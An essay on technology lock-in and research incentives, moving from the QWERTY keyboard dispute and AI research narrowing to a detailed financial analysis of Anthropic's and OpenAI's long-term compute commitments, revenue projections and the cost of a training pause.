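The test is a fair way to assign blame, but it understates the problem. Cowan later modelled a choice between technologies whose quality nobody knows. Each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is. Buyers who think only of themselves stop experimenting sooner than a planner who counted the value of the information to everyone. In the reactor case, the loss may have been that utilities never compared the alternatives.

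### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, a 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the most famous case of lock-in. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched.

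David relied on experiments by the US Navy in 1944. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours of training to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY, and were 74 per cent faster by the end. If that were generally true, almost every office in the world would be wasting money by using QWERTY.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the experiments comparing QWERTY with the Dvorak keyboard and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, was probably involved in the Navy's tests. A 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining typists, and ergonomic research put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at about 2 to 6 per cent.

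A keyboard 5 per cent faster than QWERTY would save somebody who types for 1,000 hours a year about 48 hours. If retraining took 52 hours, they would recover the time in a little over a year. A full-time typist might find this worthwhile, but most people type much less and would have to wait years. On these figures, QWERTY has survived mainly because switching is seldom worth the trouble, and the world has lost very little by keeping it.

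David's defenders point out that typewriter makers designed the keyboard layout for a machine that no longer exists, and that nobody has found a better explanation than lock-in for its survival on computers. They are probably right. Sceptics reply that a technology can survive by habit without being inferior, and that anyone who says a market has chosen badly has to show both habit and inferiority. Liebowitz and Margolis add in *Should Technology Choice Be a Concern of Antitrust Policy?* (1996) that people do abandon established standards, as they did when compact discs replaced records.

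### Research goes where the profits are

When a company chooses a research project, it also chooses which technology to improve. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for years that markets can lead companies to choose badly even when research is well funded. His 2023 paper, *Distorted Innovation*, brings the argument together, drawing on energy, health care and automation.

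Suppose a company can spend 100 on improving either a coal plant, which will earn 150 but do 80 of damage to other people's health, or a solar panel, which will earn 120 and do no damage. The company would make a profit of 50 from coal and 20 from solar, so it chooses coal. Society loses 30 as a result, when it would have gained 20 from solar. The coal research also makes the next coal project easier, so the mistake grows in the same way as Arthur's A. In a 2012 article, Acemoglu and three co-authors concluded that a tax on pollution and subsidies for clean research could correct this. If clean and dirty energy were close enough substitutes, the subsidies could end once clean technology had caught up.

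Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that car companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less for the combustion engine. Companies that had mostly worked on combustion engines also tended to continue with them. The study gives some support to Acemoglu's mechanism, though patents don't measure how much better off people would have been with a different mix of technologies. Another measured case is the cancer drug companies that preferred short trials and neglected treatments that would have saved more years of life.

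*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, finds that scientists at large American companies published less and less from 1980 to 2007 in a range of industries. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, while their valuation of its patents held steady. Inventors kept using published science, so it was still useful, but companies had become less willing to produce it themselves.

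This is consistent with the evidence that listed companies' research spending grew, because they were spending more on development and less on basic science, which rivals can use for free. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer later found that companies published more when their own inventions drew on the research and less when their rivals' inventions did. A company whose rivals use its research could therefore cut basic science even if it were willing to wait for returns.

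For some years AI looked like an exception. In the 2010s Google, Microsoft and Facebook hired leading academics and let them publish, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design the next year, a very clear case of what Arora and his co-authors describe, rivals profiting from a company's science.

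### Ideas that suited the available chips

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She used the title as her name for this kind of lock-in.

Her main example is the neural network, the system of adjustable numbers that underlies modern AI. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the late 1980s. But a neural network needs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and ordinary processors do them mostly in sequence. Companies sold graphics chips that worked in parallel, but designed them for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

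Hooker's history shows that hardware can delay a good idea by decades, but not that today's chips are suppressing a better idea than neural networks. Neural networks eventually succeeded even though the computer industry had not planned for them, so such a delay need not be permanent. Hooker worries that this kind of recovery is getting harder, because chipmakers now design specifically for neural networks. Researchers whose idea needs different hardware would have to persuade someone to pay for a new chip before they could show that the idea worked. Capsule networks, for example, an alternative that Geoffrey Hinton proposed, ran poorly on existing chips.

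In Arthur's terms, transformers could be A. Every successful model gives companies a reason to write better software and design better chips for the next one. Nobody knows whether a B exists, and searching for one could cost billions of dollars. Investors have paid for some of this search. Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, left Meta in late 2025 and found backers for a company with a different approach. Safe Superintelligence has also found backers for research without a product to sell. These investors are the far-sighted owners Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, although their funds are small compared with what the leading companies spend on transformers.

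### Whether commercial money has narrowed AI research

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured the diversity of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers, received more attention, and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. This supports the worry that early commercial choices fix AI's direction, but the study predates ChatGPT.

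*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Industry funded less than 2 per cent of them in 2015 and more than 11 per cent in 2020. Industry-funded papers were three times as likely as papers with other funding to be highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another. The data end in 2022, before the period of greatest commercial investment.

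Both studies measure what researchers wrote about and whom they cited, so neither can show that company money caused the narrowing. Researchers would also have moved towards neural networks if those worked better, and dropping methods that fail is a good reason for a field to narrow. A more convincing test would compare similar researchers who did and did not receive company money, or track what researchers studied before and after they received it.

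Control over the largest systems has shifted to companies. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Universities were still the main source of highly cited research. Academics can therefore propose new methods, but often need a company to test them at full scale.

The evidence that companies are publishing less is stronger. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing budget, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall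 comes from new questions and newly added companies, so it exaggerates how much any one company changed.

Commercial funding does not always lead companies to publish less. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model and a description of its training method, and other companies soon copied the method. A company that is behind may gain customers and recruits by publishing, while the leaders have more to lose. This fits the finding that companies publish less when rivals can use the work. Secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods, so publishing less does not always make AI less safe.

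The evidence suggests that companies' safety research has changed focus more than it has declined. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found little work on addictive features, medical uses or persuasion.

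Acemoglu's argument predicts roughly this pattern. A company must make a model follow instructions before selling it, so the company gains from alignment research, whereas a study showing that a successful product is addictive might drive customers away. But the pattern also has an innocent explanation, since companies worried about catastrophe would concentrate on testing before release too. Companies may also study their products' harms without publishing, and counting papers can't distinguish this from neglect.

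How companies divide staff and computing between capability and safety matters more than the papers they publish, but outsiders know much less about it. OpenAI promised compute to its safety team and Anthropic moved engineers to safety work, but neither company regularly published figures for both kinds of work, so outsiders can't tell how much either step changed the balance. Some evidence comes from former employees, such as Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who left OpenAI in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. His account is evidence that a commercial laboratory closes off some directions, though he didn't say that they were safer ones.

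## What the AI companies' spending commitments assume

A company can also commit itself by contract. Suppliers need years to make AI chips, build data centres and connect them to power, so AI companies have to order computing capacity long before they know how many customers will want it. Once a company signs, it must pay even if its forecast of demand was wrong.

Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that orders too little computing capacity loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case near the tenth percentile, meaning it expected demand to be higher about nine times in ten.

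Anthropic had ordered too little compute in advance for the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.0 billion that quarter on short-term compute, which it told investors cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic didn't disclose the difference, but a premium of 13 per cent would have accounted for the quarter's entire $567 million operating loss.

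### Contracts that are hard to leave

On 10 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to 30 September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under deals that set no fixed sum. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the total excludes these payments.

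*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) lists the main contracts and their cancellation terms. The Google figure below is later and comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Sum | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years from delivery | No, except on default |
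| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or missed targets |
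| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |

The Amazon and Google contracts contain a "true-up" clause. If Anthropic has used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it must pay the remaining $20 billion anyway. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Sacra's profile of Anthropic (2026) puts contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned at $13.8 billion, about one sixty-fifth of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers.

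### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, or $44.3 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments are about 20 times that. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reported a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, which brings the ratio down to 11. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and the month's subscriptions by 12, so it will match a year's revenue only if customers keep spending as they did that month.

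Both ratios compare nearly two decades of payments with one year of sales, so the yearly payments are more informative. Anthropic has published only the first year's figure and the total to 2030. If the payments grow at a constant rate, that rate is about 25 per cent a year. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need for these payments to take up 58 per cent of it, the share that compute took up in the third quarter.

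| Year to 30 September | Payments | Revenue needed | Multiple of October's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | $122 billion | 1.5 |
| 2028 | $88 billion | $152 billion | 1.9 |
| 2029 | $110 billion | $190 billion | 2.3 |
| 2030 | $138 billion | $237 billion | 2.9 |

Growth has to be fastest in the first year. To average $122 billion, the run rate would have to rise by about $8.4 billion a month from its September level, and it rose by $10 billion in October.

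Suppose instead that Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, that it ordered no more compute, and that its other cash costs stayed at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year. Its spending would exceed its revenue by $12 billion in the first year and by about $80 billion in the fourth. Anthropic held $132 billion at the end of September and expected about $117 billion more from its share sales, which together would cover the shortfalls past the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out around the end of 2029.

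These rough figures support Amodei's claim that Anthropic has planned for slow growth. The company would survive several bad years, but it would still owe about $450 billion for the years after 2030 and would struggle to raise more money.

Goldman Sachs, the bank selling the shares, forecast much higher revenue of $136 billion in 2027 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). It expected Anthropic to use up $65.7 billion of cash in 2027 and to have cash left over from 2030. Goldman also forecast an operating profit of $65 billion for 2030, which implies costs of around $535 billion that year, more than three times the payments Anthropic has already signed for. The forecast therefore assumes that Anthropic will sign many more contracts.

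### A $104 billion loss that used little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months, three times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, $94.3 billion of the net loss came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 note becomes exchangeable for $300 of shares, the company has to record a $200 loss, even though it has paid out no money.

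A further $10.4 billion came mostly from the accounting for financing deals with partners, and other income offset about $2 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported that the charge for convertible notes grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025 as Anthropic's valuation climbed. The notes do cost existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink when the lenders get shares cheaply. But Anthropic's day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, according to Sacra.

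### OpenAI's plans are harder to check

OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare its payments with its revenue year by year. Altman gave an overall figure in November 2025, writing that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected revenue to reach an annual rate of just over $20 billion by the end of that year, so the total commitments were about 70 times that annual rate.

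Most of the other figures come from unnamed sources. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and earn more than $280 billion in revenue that year. Its 2025 revenue was reportedly $13.1 billion, so revenue would have to grow about 84 per cent a year for five years. The $600 billion covers a shorter period than Altman's $1.4 trillion, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had reduced its plans or was counting different things.

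The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more cash than it took in through 2029. In February 2026 the publication reported that OpenAI had raised this forecast by more than $100 billion and extended it through 2030. If both reports are right, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March covers little more than half of the total, which would help explain why it was looking for money again by the autumn.

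### What a three-month delay would cost

Fixed payments make profit very sensitive to sales. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 10 per cent lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been $2.3 billion instead of $567 million.

If Anthropic stopped training and releasing new models for three months but kept selling its existing ones, it would still owe almost all of a quarter of the first year's payments, which is $17.7 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If the delay left all of that compute idle, Anthropic would be paying about $11.7 billion for computers it was not using.

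The true cost would probably be lower, because staff would keep using Claude and Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply. It could sell some of the spare capacity to those customers or give it to safety researchers. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, safety work received 6 per cent of the company's research compute in a sample week in July.

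Even ending the SpaceXAI contract, the easiest to leave, would not save Anthropic any money during a delay this short. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity and requires 90 days' notice, which is as long as the delay. Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period and then lose the computers just as it wanted to start training again.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' spending and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. If a delay kept its run rate flat for three months when it would otherwise have risen by $8.4 billion a month, Anthropic would lose about $3 billion of revenue during the delay. Its run rate would then be $25 billion a year lower than planned until it caught up.

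Idle computers and lost sales together would cost Anthropic at most about $15 billion during the delay, or 6 per cent of the cash it had after its listing. The company could afford that. By the same method, idle computers would cost no more than $5.4 billion in a six-week delay like the one Amodei announced in November, during which some research continued.

Anthropic's lenders add to the pressure. Broadcom may have to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it pay rent on chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the debt into shares at a 15 per cent discount to the market price. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in instalments that depend on how much computing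 capacity Anthropic brings into use, Mint's *Explained* reported.

A company with twenty years of commitments has strong reasons to worry about the next quarter's sales. If it rented computers by the month, it could cut its spending whenever it paused training, but it would pay more the rest of the time. It could instead negotiate the right to postpone payments when a board or regulator halts training for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for that right, and none of the cancellation terms that Tom's Hardware listed includes it.

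### Power, memory and ageing chips

Anthropic's commitments allow for some physical shortages, such as a supplier failing to find enough electricity. Nscale bills Anthropic only for delivered capacity, and Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A shortage would leave Anthropic with less compute, but it wouldn't have to pay for the missing capacity. It has much less protection if the capacity is delivered but customer demand is too low.

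Electricity is the most immediate constraint. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he could have chips he was unable to plug in. In June 2026, American regulators ordered the country's regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

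Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued in late 2025 that power would probably not stop the American data-centre build-out, because AI companies can afford to pay far more for it than other users. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about $500 million of electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour. Its chips and buildings cost tens of billions of dollars, so even tripling the price of power would add only about $1 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly agreed in September to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But makers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill, so paying more does not immediately produce more equipment.

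Memory is scarce for a similar reason. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. Micron has said that this type takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chey Tae-won, who chairs the group that owns SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that shortages could last until about 2030. Sceptics point to the industry's history of building too much after every shortage. Samsung and SK Hynix both lost billions of dollars on chips in 2023, when demand fell after the pandemic.

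The working life of an AI chip determines how long a company has to earn back its cost. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He thought the chips lasted two or three years. Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost over four to six years and that chips it had sold in 2020 were still in heavy use. Amazon had recently cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly.

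Anthropic leases its Broadcom chips for five years. If Burry were right, it would pay about $64 billion in rent over the last two years for outdated machines. Old chips can still earn money when compute is scarce, but they would be worth little in a glut. Broadcom has taken on some of that risk in a $63 billion deal to finance chips for Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion still owed and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders $9 billion so that they recovered 72.5 per cent of the debt. The lenders would lose the other $11 billion.

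### Whether bigger models keep paying off

The plans also assume that more compute will keep producing models that customers will pay more for. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later one of Anthropic's founders, and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows. Each cut of about 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 21 per cent.

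A small fall in prediction error can still make a model much more useful, so the formula doesn't predict how much the next model will be worth. Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that scaling alone no longer brought reliable progress and that the field needed new ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, which companies increasingly rely on, needs far more extra compute than earlier methods for the same improvement. Amodei said early in 2026 that reinforcement learning was showing the same steady gains as earlier training. Models released since then have continued to improve, which supports Amodei's view so far, but the trend may or may not last until 2030.

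If progress slowed, Anthropic could in principle stop training and earn money from the models it already had. Tom's Hardware calculated that running Claude for customers cost the company only about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. But rivals would catch up and prices would fall, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for the computers it had ordered for training.

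### The fibre-optic overbuild

American telecommunications companies made a similar bet between 1996 and 2001, when they spent more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, a claim that came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report.

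Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days against data from network operators. They found that traffic had grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996 but had since slowed to doubling about once a year. Doubling every hundred days means growing about 12.5-fold a year, or roughly 25,000-fold over four years, whereas doubling annually gives a 16-fold increase over the same period.

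Engineers then made the surplus worse by sending many colours of light through one strand, which greatly increased each cable's capacity. Common estimates suggest that operators were using less than 5 per cent of the fibre by 2001. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and WorldCom turned out to have hidden billions of dollars of costs.

AI models are also getting more efficient. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. If the price falls that far, customers have to buy two-thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. Suppliers have financed their customers before. By 2000 the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in finance, and some could not repay what they borrowed.

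The comparison with the 1990s fibre boom is weaker on demand. Most of the fibre was still unused when the crash came, whereas Anthropic rents extra computers at a premium because it can't meet its orders. Investors can also compare its forecasts with published revenue, while in the 1990s few people outside the telephone companies could measure internet traffic. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt at the end of September, although it would still owe its lease and minimum payments if sales fell, just as it would with debt.

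A crash in AI would probably leave less behind than the telecoms crash did. Much of the unused fibre was still good a decade later, and internet companies that bought capacity cheaply helped to make online video affordable. AI chips bought in 2027 will be of little use after ten years, although the buildings and power connections will last.

### Investors' doubts in autumn 2026

Freedom Bunker reported that the valuations discussed before Anthropic's listing fell in five weeks from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to $1.2 trillion. The shares still sold for more than the company had first asked. A month earlier, Zvi noted that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one step below the grade that cautious investors require. Lenders gain nothing if a company does better than expected, so they care mainly about whether it can pay its bills.

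Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI industry claims, saw no "chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet the projections circulating in October. Zvi thought the projections were modest in many ways and was willing to bet on them if a sceptic offered good enough odds.

An investor who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November and wants a return of 10 per cent a year needs the company to be worth about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2030. That is 65 times the $33.6 billion of free cash flow that Goldman forecasts for that year, so even if the forecast is right, most of the return depends on growth in the 2030s.

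Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares on 27 November for between $90 and $92, according to his *Form 4* (2026), the notice that American executives must file when they trade their company's shares. That was above the offer price but below the first day's close.

The money Anthropic raised is also imperfect evidence of outside confidence. More than a fifth of it came from the private sale to business partners, several of which will receive far more from Anthropic under its compute contracts than they paid for its shares.
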